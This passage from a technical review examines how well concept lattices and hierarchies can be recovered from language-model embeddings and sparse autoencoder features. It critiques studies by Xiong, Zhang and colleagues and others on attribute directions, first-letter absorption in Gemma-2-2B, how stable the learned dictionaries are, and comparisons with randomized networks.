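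An object's embedding is the model's last hidden layer, averaged over the tokens of its name and then over its synonyms, so the embedding for German shepherd also includes "alsatian". Averaging reduces the effect of any one name. The names appear without a surrounding sentence, so a word like "chicken" has the same embedding whether it means the animal or the food.

The first test measured how well the fitted directions and thresholds reproduced GPT-4o's crosses. The second measured how well the inclusion score recovered WordNet's order. The table gives the range of F1 scores, in percent, for LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison method uses simple averages of embeddings.

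| Dataset | Crosses, fitted directions | Crosses, averages | Order, fitted directions | Order, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 81.8–83.2 | 50.1–63.7 | 72.1–77.1 | 63.4–66.7 |
| Plants | 81.7–83.2 | 51.3–63.3 | 57.1–71.4 | 60.5–63.8 |
| Food | 78.2–80.1 | 51.2–68.1 | 62.0–75.6 | 50.6–55.7 |
| Events | 69.7–71.5 | 52.2–63.9 | 61.8–68.3 | 55.0–59.1 |
| Cognition | 74.1–75.4 | 56.3–68.4 | 61.1–69.6 | 52.6–56.8 |

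Random directions scored 45–50% for crosses and 33–51% for order. The fitted directions beat the averages in every comparison except the order of plants in Mistral, where the fitted directions scored 57.1% and the averages scored 60.5%. Xiong also compared LLaMA-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition. Xiong suggests that abstract concepts depend on attributes that are harder to represent than shape or habitat.

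For the order of foods, random directions had a precision of 25%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 33.3% in two of the models. A method gets exactly these scores if it gives the same answer for every pair, half the pairs are correct, and the scores are averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. The test therefore seems to have used equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs, so the other random results can be compared with a guessing level of 50%.

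Xiong doesn't specify the cutoff for the inclusion score or explain how the incorrect pairs were chosen. The cutoff matters because the possible scores are close together. The choice of pairs affects how difficult the task is, because similarity alone is enough to reject "a poodle is a kind of salmon", but rejecting "a dog is a kind of poodle" also requires knowing which concept is more general.

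### Fitting directions to labels

The directions are fitted to GPT-4o's labels, so a fair test needs objects that were not used in the fitting. Xiong mentions a training set but describes no split between training and test objects.

A test on the training objects could be very misleading, because flat boundaries are flexible in high dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to d + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points have no special alignment. Nearly all divisions remain possible until the number of points approaches 2d. Embeddings in LLaMA3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the largest dataset has 7,704 objects. A flat boundary could therefore reproduce almost any set of labels for each attribute in any of the five datasets, even a random one.

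The results suggest that the fitted directions did not simply memorize the labels. Memorizing would have been easiest for events, the smallest dataset, but events had the lowest scores for crosses. The method also smooths its estimates of how the embeddings vary, which makes memorizing harder.

Even a random split would put closely related animals in both the training and test sets. If the training set includes beagles and the test set includes basset hounds, their embeddings and attributes are probably so similar that the test is easy. It would be stricter to fit the directions on animals other than dogs and then test whether they work for dogs.

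Random directions are also a weak comparison, because they don't use the labels. A better comparison would shuffle each attribute's labels among the objects, fit new directions and repeat the tests on new objects. Such controls have changed the interpretation of related work. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data can produce results similar to those of another paper on how language models arrange concepts.

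The labels may also account for part of the recovered order. Xiong uses no WordNet links to compute the inclusion scores, but GPT-4o probably gave "poodle" most of the attributes it gave "dog". Comparing the labels without the embeddings would show how much of the order they already contain. The labels may also explain why Xiong finds the directions for "eat grasses" and "eat plants" close together, since two attributes with nearly the same labels get nearly the same fitted direction in any set of embeddings.

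### Tests of meets and joins

For each dataset, Xiong drew 200 pairs of concepts that shared at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet. The correct meet was the pair's lowest shared descendant, and the correct join was their lowest shared ancestor. The soft formulas ranked all candidates by how closely their profiles matched. They had a higher mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) than random scores and averages of the two embeddings. The advantage was largest for physical concepts.

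WordNet is a poor test of meets, however, because its hierarchy is almost a tree. The animal dataset has 7,342 objects and 7,473 hypernyms, which appear to be links to more general terms. A tree with that many objects has 7,341 links, so only about 130 links would give a term an additional parent. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only when one is above the other, and their meet is then the lower one. Pairs such as "canine" and "domestic animal" are more informative, because WordNet places "dog" under both and neither is above the other. Xiong doesn't report how many of the 200 pairs were of this kind.

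The published examples are mixed. The top joins for dog and wolf include the reasonable "predator", "animal" and "canine", but also "pet". For sparrow and robin, they include "beak" and "chirp", which are not kinds of animals. The top meets for horse and zebra include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. In a concept lattice, the meet of two groups with no common members is a concept with no members.

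Still, the joins are mostly more general than the meets, as they should be, even though the printed formulas give joins the larger set of attributes and should therefore favour specific terms. Either the program that produced the results uses different formulas, or the inclusion score does not measure what it was defined to measure. Repeating the test with the minimum and maximum exchanged would help determine which explanation is right.

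### What the results still support

The evidence is strongest for the attribute directions, which reproduced the crosses better than the averages did in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 7 to 33 percentage points. If this holds for new kinds of objects, many everyday attributes can be read from the last layer with a flat boundary.

The evidence for the order is weaker. Profiles built from the directions distinguished correct from incorrect pairs better than chance in all 15 combinations, and better than averages in 14. This suggests that the embeddings contain some information about which concepts are related and which are more general. The results don't favour a lattice over a tree, since WordNet is nearly a tree.

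A researcher could test the lattice itself by building a table from the directions, computing its formal concepts and comparing them with those of GPT-4o's table. Xiong compares the crosses and the order of pairs, but not the two lattices. Good results for crosses don't guarantee a good lattice, because an object is recognized as a member of a concept only if its crosses for all the concept's attributes are right. If each cross had an independent 85% chance of being correct, an object that belongs to a concept with five attributes would be recognized as a member only 44% of the time.

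None of these tests shows that the model uses the order. Xiong proposes steering a model by moving its embeddings towards the meet of two attributes to enforce both, or towards a join to make the output more general. With the correct formula for the meet, this experiment would test whether the regions affect the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear whether this order requires a large language model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the geometry of "is a kind of" relations from how often words appear near each other. The predicted geometry applies to word2vec, a much simpler method for producing word embeddings, and also fits large language models well. Fitting the same attribute directions to word2vec embeddings would show how much of the recovered order comes from word co-occurrence alone.

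## Lattices built from sparse autoencoder features

Xiong chose the attributes in advance and fitted directions to labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so nobody knows beforehand what they respond to or how they are related. Zhang and colleagues have done the most detailed study of lattices built from such features. They began with artificial data and added a study of Gemma-2-2B when they revised their paper in November 2026.

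### A hierarchy from clusters that had none

The artificial data were the twelve overlapping clusters of points described earlier, whose labels have no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues computed each cluster's exact closure from its training points. They called a cluster a parent if its closure contained another whole cluster, and a child if it lay inside another cluster's closure and its own closure contained no other cluster.

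Very sparse dictionaries separated the clusters poorly. With an L0 of about 2, 59% of clusters in ReLU dictionaries and 76% in Top-K dictionaries had the same closure as another cluster. With an L0 of about 64, the closures of 75% of clusters in ReLU dictionaries and 73% in Top-K dictionaries contained no other whole cluster. When more features are active on each point, the points in a cluster share more features, so the cluster's closure is smaller.

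But the dictionaries still produced the false hierarchy described earlier, mostly with inner clusters as parents of outer ones. This can happen when, for example, one cluster lies at position 2 on a line, another lies at position 5, and every feature is active to the right of some threshold. Any feature active at 2 is also active at 5, but a feature with a threshold of 4 is active only at 5. The outer cluster then looks like a special case of the inner one, although they are only next to each other. Real dictionaries also contain features that are active to the left of their thresholds, which weakens the effect.

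The false hierarchy still helped to predict labelling mistakes. For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues selected the combination of features that matched it best, then checked which cluster that combination fitted most closely. For parent clusters, the combination fitted a different cluster more closely in 83% of cases with ReLU and 80% with Top-K, compared with 2.5% and 4.8% for child clusters. When a label was wrong, it usually named the cluster with the largest share of its own points inside the parent's closure. A researcher could therefore use the lattice to find labels that need checking, even if the lattice's order has no meaning.

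### The first-letter test

For the language model, Zhang and colleagues used the first-letter task from Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption. The objects were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token appeared in a short prompt after two examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The researchers recorded the activations on the token itself after layer 12.

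The human concepts were the 26 letters, so the concept "s" contained every token starting with "s" or "S". This task is useful because the correct order is known exactly. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The activations also contain information about the first letter, since a linear classifier identified it with 95.8% accuracy.

For the benchmark *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders to compare training methods. Zhang and colleagues took their dictionaries from 36 of these, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Each size came in six levels of sparsity, from about 20 to almost 700 active features per token. Zhang and colleagues counted a feature as active whenever its activation was positive, and set the share required for relaxed inclusion at 70%. They chose features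 on 80% of the tokens and measured the results on the other 20%.

### Choosing a node for each letter

To compare a letter with the features, Zhang and colleagues had to find its place in the lattice, which they call its node. Almost no feature is active on every token of a letter, so the exact closure placed nearly every concept at the top of the lattice and was of little use.

They therefore used the looser rule from the toy table, under which a feature covers a letter if it is active on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens. With this rule, intersecting all the covering features, as in classical formal concept analysis, gave sets that were too small. For 84% of letters in Top-K dictionaries and 99% in ReLU dictionaries, the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's own tokens. The toy table has the same problem, which gets worse with more features. If ten features are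 each independently active on 90% of a letter's tokens, all ten are active together on only 35%.

The solution was to use only the smallest covering feature, the one active on the fewest tokens. In the toy table, this is c, so the node of C is the set of tokens t2 to t5. With this rule, only 3–4% of letters fell outside their own node. A letter counted as having no node if even its smallest covering feature was active on more than half of all tokens.

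Using the smallest feature instead of the intersection makes the nodes usable, but it loses much of what a lattice offers because each node then depends on a single feature. It also isn't the best rule for all data. For the artificial clusters, the intersection excluded other clusters more often than the smallest feature did, because isolating a cluster usually takes several boundaries.

### What a letter's node contains

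Few nodes matched their letter. In just 5% of the 936 cases (26 letters in each of 36 dictionaries), the node contained the letter's tokens and at least 70% of the node's tokens started with that letter. The share was 9% for Top-K dictionaries and 2% for ReLU dictionaries. In another 55% of cases, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was typically 2.7 times as large as that set of tokens. In the rest, the node also contained another letter's tokens, or there was no node.

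Choosing the smallest covering feature does not explain the mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the feature with the highest F1 score for each letter, they got the same feature in 63% of cases, and still only 5% of nodes matched.

The extra tokens mostly had the letter near the start. Depending on the letter, a node contained 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place and 3–27% of those with it in neither of the first two places. The node for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", names from computer code in which "b" starts the second word. The best short description of a node is therefore roughly "the letter near the start". Four simple descriptions and a rule written by a language model all had F1 scores of only 0.55–0.65.

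Most of the tokens missing from a node were not English. For example, the node for "b" missed Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-". The model itself seems to represent the first letter of the missing tokens weakly, so the dictionary is probably not the cause. For nodes that contained their letter plus extra tokens, the linear classifier was typically right on 97% of the letter's tokens inside the node but only 36% of those missing from it.

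A common way of testing descriptions can hide such mismatches. One rule for the node of "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from inside and outside the node, whereas most of the vocabulary is outside. Suppose a rule accepts 95% of the tokens inside a node and 5% of those outside. In a sample with equal numbers of both, 95% of the accepted tokens belong to the node. Across the whole vocabulary, if the node contains 5% of the tokens, half of the accepted tokens belong to it.

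### How nested concepts come apart

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the nodes of 1,628 human concepts. These included letters, two-letter and three-letter prefixes, properties such as a capital first letter, and 16 word lists, such as weekdays. In 1,614 pairs, one concept contains the other, which gives 58,104 cases across the 36 dictionaries. If the features followed the human order, the smaller concept would have its own node inside the node of the larger one. The table shows how often this happened, in percent:

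| Smaller concept and larger concept | Nested | Same node | Not nested | Larger has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Two-letter prefix and its letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random part of a letter and the letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list and its group | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random part of a group and the group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

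The few remaining pairs were nested the wrong way round. "Same node" means that the two concepts merged because no smaller feature covered the smaller concept. Merging keeps their order but loses the distinction between them. The random parts were the same size as the prefixes or word lists they replaced. Random parts fell outside their letter's node in 1.4% of cases, compared with 26.8% for real prefixes, so size alone rarely puts a prefix outside its letter's node.

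For example, a Top-K dictionary with about 4,000 features and an L0 of 40 places the prefix "tw" under "w" and not under "t", although every token with that prefix starts with "t". The node of "t" contains 10,347 training tokens and the node of "w" contains 5,138. The node of "w" also includes many tokens with "w" in second place, so it covers "tw". It is the smallest feature that covers "tw", so it becomes the node of "tw" as well. Only 6% of its tokens lie inside the node of "t", too few for "tw" to be placed under "t".

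This pattern is common, with prefixes lying in the node of their first letter in 96% of cases and in the node of their second letter in 44%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prefix has two parents in the dictionary but only one in the human order. Part of the disorder comes from their rule, however, because choosing one feature forces a prefix to follow one parent. A lattice could place "tw" below both parents, at their meet, but that would not give a clean concept for the prefix either. The meet of a first-letter node and a second-letter node had a median F1 of only 0.03 for the prefix.

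A prefix can be properly nested if the dictionary has a feature for it. One dictionary with about 65,000 features had a feature for "sw" that was active on 331 training tokens, 72% of them in the node of "s". Such features are rare. Zhang and colleagues looked for the best match for each prefix and found only a small feature that contained 15% of the prefix's tokens. The dictionaries may divide letters into words and word stems more than into prefixes. If so, prefixes are a hard test of whether the dictionaries contain a hierarchy.

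Word lists are a fairer test because they more often have their own features. Of the lists, 12.4% were properly nested, but most lay outside the node of their group. For example, weekdays had their own features, but these lay outside the node of "time".

### From features to meanings

A researcher can also start with the features and interpret their order. Zhang and colleagues ordered 269,580 features, about a quarter of those in the 36 dictionaries. They left out features active on fewer than 30 training tokens or on more than half of all training tokens. For each feature, they found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, which they call its upper feature. For instance, the Reuters and CNN features both had a news media feature as their upper feature.

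To test whether such pairs are true "kind of" relations, they used the language model Claude Haiku 5.5. The model saw 30 tokens on which a feature was active and 30 on which it was not, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, it saw only the rule and picked the matching tokens from a held-out sample. A pair passed if the rule for the upper feature accepted the smaller feature's tokens, and the rule for the smaller feature rejected the upper feature's other tokens. The results depended strongly on how broad the upper feature was:

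| Upper feature active on | Pairs tested | Upper rule accepts the smaller feature's tokens | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% of tokens | 40 | 81% | 70% |
| 1–10% of tokens | 37 | 54% | 32% |
| over 10% of tokens | 37 | 23% | 3% |

No pair passed when the researchers replaced the upper feature with another of the same size, so vague rules don't explain the 70% pass rate. With only 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 82%.

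The larger problem is that 87% of the features with an upper feature had one active on over 10% of tokens. Even if all the others had an upper feature active on less than 1%, only about 12% of these relations would be true "kind of" relations. Each upper feature is already the smallest that contains the feature below it, so filtering out the broad ones doesn't uncover narrower ones. Filtering leaves small, mostly accurate groups, and most features belong to none of them.

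A broad feature can contain a small one by chance. If a small feature is active on 30 random tokens, a feature active on 45% of all tokens has about a 0.5% chance of being active on at least 70% of those 30. If a dictionary has 200 independent features this broad, the chance that at least one contains the small feature is about 63%. Dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token could have this many broad features.

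The test also requires good descriptions of individual features, which are hard to get. The language model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of all the features had a rule that passed on held-out tokens. A pair may therefore fail because the rule was poor. The 70% here can't be compared directly with the 0.8% for human concepts, because the language model could describe any set of tokens in its own words, while the human concepts came from a fixed list and had to match existing features.

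### Overlaps as new concepts

Zhang and colleagues also studied meets, using the 120 pairs mentioned earlier of features that are often active together. The meet of two features almost never matched an existing feature, but for 37 of the pairs (31%), a short rule described the meet with an F1 above 0.7.

Another language-model check sorted these 37 meets into three kinds:

- In 14, the meet was the obvious common meaning. One feature was active on ancient peoples, rulers and places, such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", and another on words for old or outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both were active on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity".
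- In 16, the meet captured only part of what the two features shared.
- In seven, the language model found nothing in common between the two features, yet their meet was a clear concept. One feature seemed to be about forms and translations of "add", and the other about arranging and sorting. Their meet contained verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing and deleting, and its rule had an F1 of 0.94.

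Zhang and colleagues take the last group as evidence that two features can contain fragments of a meaning that only their combination makes clear. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that a feature's description was incomplete. Every token in a meet activates both features, so the feature labelled "add" was already active on words for "delete". The meet may therefore have revealed a mistake in the label more than a new meaning. Better descriptions of the single features would help to decide between these explanations.

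Rules for the tokens on which only one of the two features was active rarely worked. On average they did no better than guessing, and they accepted only 27% of the tokens they were meant to describe but 34–41% of the tokens on which both features were active. These shared tokens seem to include the most typical ones for both features, leaving each feature with a mixture of other tokens that has no clear theme.

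However, frequent co-activation doesn't guarantee a meaningful overlap. Six of the 120 meets had no describable pattern, including some from features that were active together 18 times as often as expected. The language model's ratings didn't help identify the well-described meets either, since it rated 38% of them and 37% of the others as capturing what the two features shared.

Meets can also represent combinations of human concepts. No single feature matched "has a leading space and a capital letter" well, but the meet of the nodes for the two properties had an F1 above 0.7 in 36% of the dictionaries. When Zhang and colleagues combined letters with one of these properties, the F1 of the meet closely followed the F1 of the weaker node, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

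Getting from a description back to the right place in the lattice is harder. For each of the 37 well-described meets, Zhang and colleagues collected all the tokens that fitted its rule and looked for the node of that set. On average, only 19% of the tokens in that node fitted the rule. In 24 cases, the node was a third, much larger feature. For example, the rule for one meet was about farming terms, but the node found for it was a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A researcher who wants to use a meet later should therefore store its features as well as its description.

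### Absorption in the lattice

Chanin and colleagues identified absorption by switching features off. This test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure to work at any layer.

Zhang and colleagues used their thresholds. They selected one or more parent features for each letter, starting with the feature most closely aligned with the letter's direction in the linear classifier. They then counted a token as absorbed if the classifier recognized its first letter, no parent feature was active, and another active feature supplied at least 40% of the activation's component in the letter's direction.

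The absorption rate was 22–32% in Top-K dictionaries with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20–40. It was at most 2.4% in Top-K dictionaries with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in ReLU dictionaries.

Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, none of which lay below its parent in the lattice. We might expect them to lie there if absorbing features are special cases of their parents, as "short" is of "starts with s". In 99.99% of cases, the two were incomparable, meaning neither contained the other.

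This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because absorption removes the overlap that would place one feature inside the other, as in the artificial example by Chanin and colleagues.

The human labels, which absorption can't change, provide a better argument. About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter in question. Many of these features represented a word together with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", so they are not special cases of "starts with l".

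For example, in the Top-K dictionary with about 4,000 features and an L0 of 40, the parent feature for the letter "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with "s". Other features absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature for the letter sequence "st" accounted for 306 of the 486. That feature was active on tokens such as "stasis", but also on "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with "s". "Starts with s" and "contains st" overlap, and the dictionary activated only the "st" feature on the shared tokens.

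Both kinds of absorption may exist. The "short" feature that Chanin and colleagues found in layer 3 was active only on variants of that word, which all start with "s". Zhang and colleagues studied layer 12, where features may depend more on meaning and less on spelling.

In larger dictionaries, the absorbed tokens are spread across many features. With about 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing features, and the top 26 accounted for half of its absorbed tokens. Repairing one absorbing feature would therefore restore few of the missing crosses.

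Lowering the threshold for activity would not easily restore them either. In Top-K dictionaries, the parent usually had a positive score on the tokens where only a more specific feature was active, but its score was not among the K highest. When K was 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so keeping a few more features per token would rarely include it.

Only 19% of the tokens missing from a letter's node were absorbed, so a gap in a feature does not by itself show absorption. Across dictionaries, the share of tokens that the parent missed barely correlated with the absorption rate (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only misses where another feature associated with the letter was active and did not lie below the parent. But the lattice identified individual absorbing features no better than a simple measure, the share of a feature's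 tokens that start with the letter.

### How the relation changes with sparsity

The same kind of parent and child can look very different in dictionaries with different values of L0. Here a child is any other feature with at least half of its tokens in the letter, and the parent is the letter's main feature. The table gives averages over the letters for three Top-K dictionaries with about 65,000 features:

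| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent is active when a child is active | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Letter's tokens with a child but no parent active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Parent's tokens that start with the letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letters with at least half their tokens in the parent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, absorption is common, and the parent is inactive on many tokens where a child is active. At 160, most children are active only on tokens where the parent is also active, as they should be in a hierarchy. At 640, this is true of almost all children, but the parent is now active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it no longer represents a single letter.

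Zhang and colleagues describe absorption, hierarchy and polysemanticity as stages of one relation. But the three dictionaries were trained separately, so the table compares averages and doesn't follow individual features as they change.

Inclusion is not enough to establish a hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues require a parent feature to be active whenever its child is, and the densest of the three dictionaries does best by that measure. But a feature that is active on a large share of tokens will be active wherever many other features are, whatever those features mean. Grandien and colleagues also require each feature to be interpretable and each parent to be more general than its child. In the first-letter test, most of the tokens that activate the parent do not start with the letter, even in the dictionary with an L0 of 160.

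### One task and one threshold

All the Gemma results come from one layer of one model, and from single words or fragments in the same kind of prompt, so features for topics, arguments or sentence structure had little chance to appear. The task in the prompt is also to give the first letter, so the activations may contain more information about spelling than they would in ordinary text. Each token counts once, which gives a rare fragment like "stal" as much weight as a common word. Repeating the test on ordinary text would change these frequencies, and probably many of the inclusions.

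The 70% threshold determines which features cover a concept, whether a node matches a letter, and whether one feature lies inside another. Relaxed inclusion is not transitive, so longer chains are unreliable. A small change in the threshold can remove a concept's node. In the toy table, c covers exactly 80% of C. If we raise the threshold to 85%, only a still covers C, and since a is active on every token, C no longer has a node. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold by hand and report only partial checks of other values.

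They also added some analyses after seeing their first results, including the count of tokens with the letter in second place. The interpretation "the letter near the start" therefore needs a test on new data. A good test would use only the sizes of the letters' nodes to predict, before looking, which prefixes end up under their second letter in another model.

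## Whether the order belongs to the model, the data or the dictionary

Even if such a prediction held in another model, the order among features might not come from what the network computes. A cross in the table depends on the network, the input in that row and the dictionary that contains the feature, so changing any of the three can create or remove an inclusion.

### Accidental inclusions in a narrow corpus

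Suppose the rows are 1,000 sentences from recipes. A feature for cooking is active on 900 of them. A feature for temperature is active on 20, and the cooking feature is active on all 20 as well. The table therefore satisfies the implication that "temperature" implies "cooking". Adding sentences about the weather changes this:

| Sentences in the table | With "temperature" | Also with "cooking" | Share |
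|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes only | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Plus 1 about the weather | 21 | 20 | 95% |
| Plus 9 about the weather | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Plus 60 about the weather | 80 | 20 | 25% |

One sentence breaks the exact inclusion, and nine break relaxed inclusion at 70%.

The inclusion was weak evidence from the start. "Cooking" is active on 90% of the sentences, so even if the two features were independent, all 20 temperature sentences would activate it with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In a mixed corpus where "cooking" is active on 9% of sentences, that probability would be about 10⁻²¹, so the same result would rule out chance. The number of temperature sentences matters too. With 20 sentences and no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions in similar text could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 sentences, the limit is 1%.

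For a fixed set of features, adding a row can remove exact implications but never create them. Every old intent remains an intent, and each new one is the intersection of an old intent with the new row's features, so one row can at most double the number of formal concepts. An exact lattice keeps growing as long as new text contains new combinations of features.

Researchers can guard against some of these accidents by using separate data. Grandien and colleagues built their feature hierarchies on 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000. This exposes inclusions that hold in only one sample, but both samples came from the same collection, so detecting a bias in the collection itself requires a second corpus.

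Comparing many pairs of features also produces accidental inclusions. A dictionary of 65,000 features has about 4.2 billion ordered pairs, so if one pair in a million showed an inclusion by chance, there would be about 4,200 false inclusions. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) faced a similar problem in searching for neurons that respond to particular medical diagnoses. It left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, shuffled the patients' labels many times, and corrected for the number of pairs with a max-statistic, which compares each real score with the highest score anywhere in a shuffled copy. Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed. The same correction would work for inclusions between features.

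### Different dictionaries, different orders

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same features. They trained eight dictionaries on the small language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. They took a feature to carry new information if adding it improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, and to repeat information already in the smaller dictionary if adding it made the reconstruction worse. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to add new information.

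By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features to it in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. A lattice built on the smaller dictionary has no single feature for this phrase.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every coloured shape with six features, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one per coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one, which is sparser.

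The two dictionaries give different lattices for the same nine objects. The six-feature dictionary produces 17 formal concepts: the top, three colours, three shapes, nine coloured shapes and the bottom. "Blue square" is the meet of "blue" and "square". The nine-feature dictionary produces only 11: the top, the nine coloured shapes and the bottom. The set of blue objects is no longer an extent, so this lattice doesn't show that a blue square and a blue circle have something in common. A researcher who saw only the second lattice might conclude that the network had no concept of colour.

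To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It learned 2,304 more basic directions and rewrote each original as a sum of about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, became a combination that included science, famous people and German. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the basic directions explained only 55% of the variance in the originals.

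This decomposition can also conflict with the order in a concept lattice. A direction for Einstein may contain a "German" component even if the dictionary's "German" feature is inactive on his name. The lattice would then show no inclusion between the Einstein and German features.

Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries with about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of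 features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise.

An inclusion between two features can recur in a second dictionary only if both features do. If the shared features were spread evenly, about 18% of the links in the Pythia dictionaries would have both features there, and about 9% of those in the Llama dictionaries. A meet of three features would recur even less often. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features, and higher after longer training. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than Top-K ones. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed, so agreement within that collection may overstate how stable its features are.

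The learned features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was almost as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features closely matched a reference feature. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They prove that dictionaries converge to the same features as the training data grows if training finds the best dictionary and only one best dictionary exists, ignoring how its features are numbered. The results with different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

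*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less pessimistic explanation. In one of its tests, 20 of 100 artificial features lay in a single plane. Training recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but divided it differently. Unstable features in language models may also come from dividing the same few dimensions in different ways. An order among groups of features could then be reproducible even if the order within each group is not.

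Lattices are easier to compare across dictionaries than directions are, because every extent is a set of tokens. If both lattices have the same tokens as rows, a researcher can look for nearly identical extents without matching any features. Across three seeds, Grandien and colleagues' Top-K hierarchies for the image network CLIP averaged 2,120 features and 3,011 links, with standard deviations of 42 and 77. They conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. Similar counts are weaker evidence than matching extents would be, because hierarchies with similar numbers of links can link different concepts.

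### Lattices from untrained networks

A feature can recur in every dictionary because it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained Top-K dictionaries on the original models and on randomized copies. Some copies had random numbers of a similar size in place of all the weights, some kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest, and some used the weights from before training. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embedding with new random numbers each time a token occurred.

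A language model then described 100 features from each dictionary and used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues did not test the order of the features.

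One possible explanation is that the text is already sparse and random weights preserve that sparsity. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz, which is also a sum of a few directions. A dictionary can recover them whether or not W has been trained.

The features did differ in the range of tokens that activated them. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, while most features in the randomized models continued to respond to one or a few particular tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which dictionaries for trained networks captured much more meaningful structure than those for random ones. Comparison with a random baseline can therefore reveal learning if the test measures a property that training changes.

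Every lattice study needs the same comparison with a randomized network. With sentences as rows, such a network could easily reproduce the recipe example, because one feature for cooking words and another for temperature words would be enough. In the first-letter test, however, a fully randomized network has no information about spelling, because it receives each token as an arbitrary number. Keeping the trained embeddings would make that test more informative, since they may contain some spelling information. For a fair comparison, the dictionaries should have the same size and L0, and the compared features should be equally frequent. Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline in their main results.

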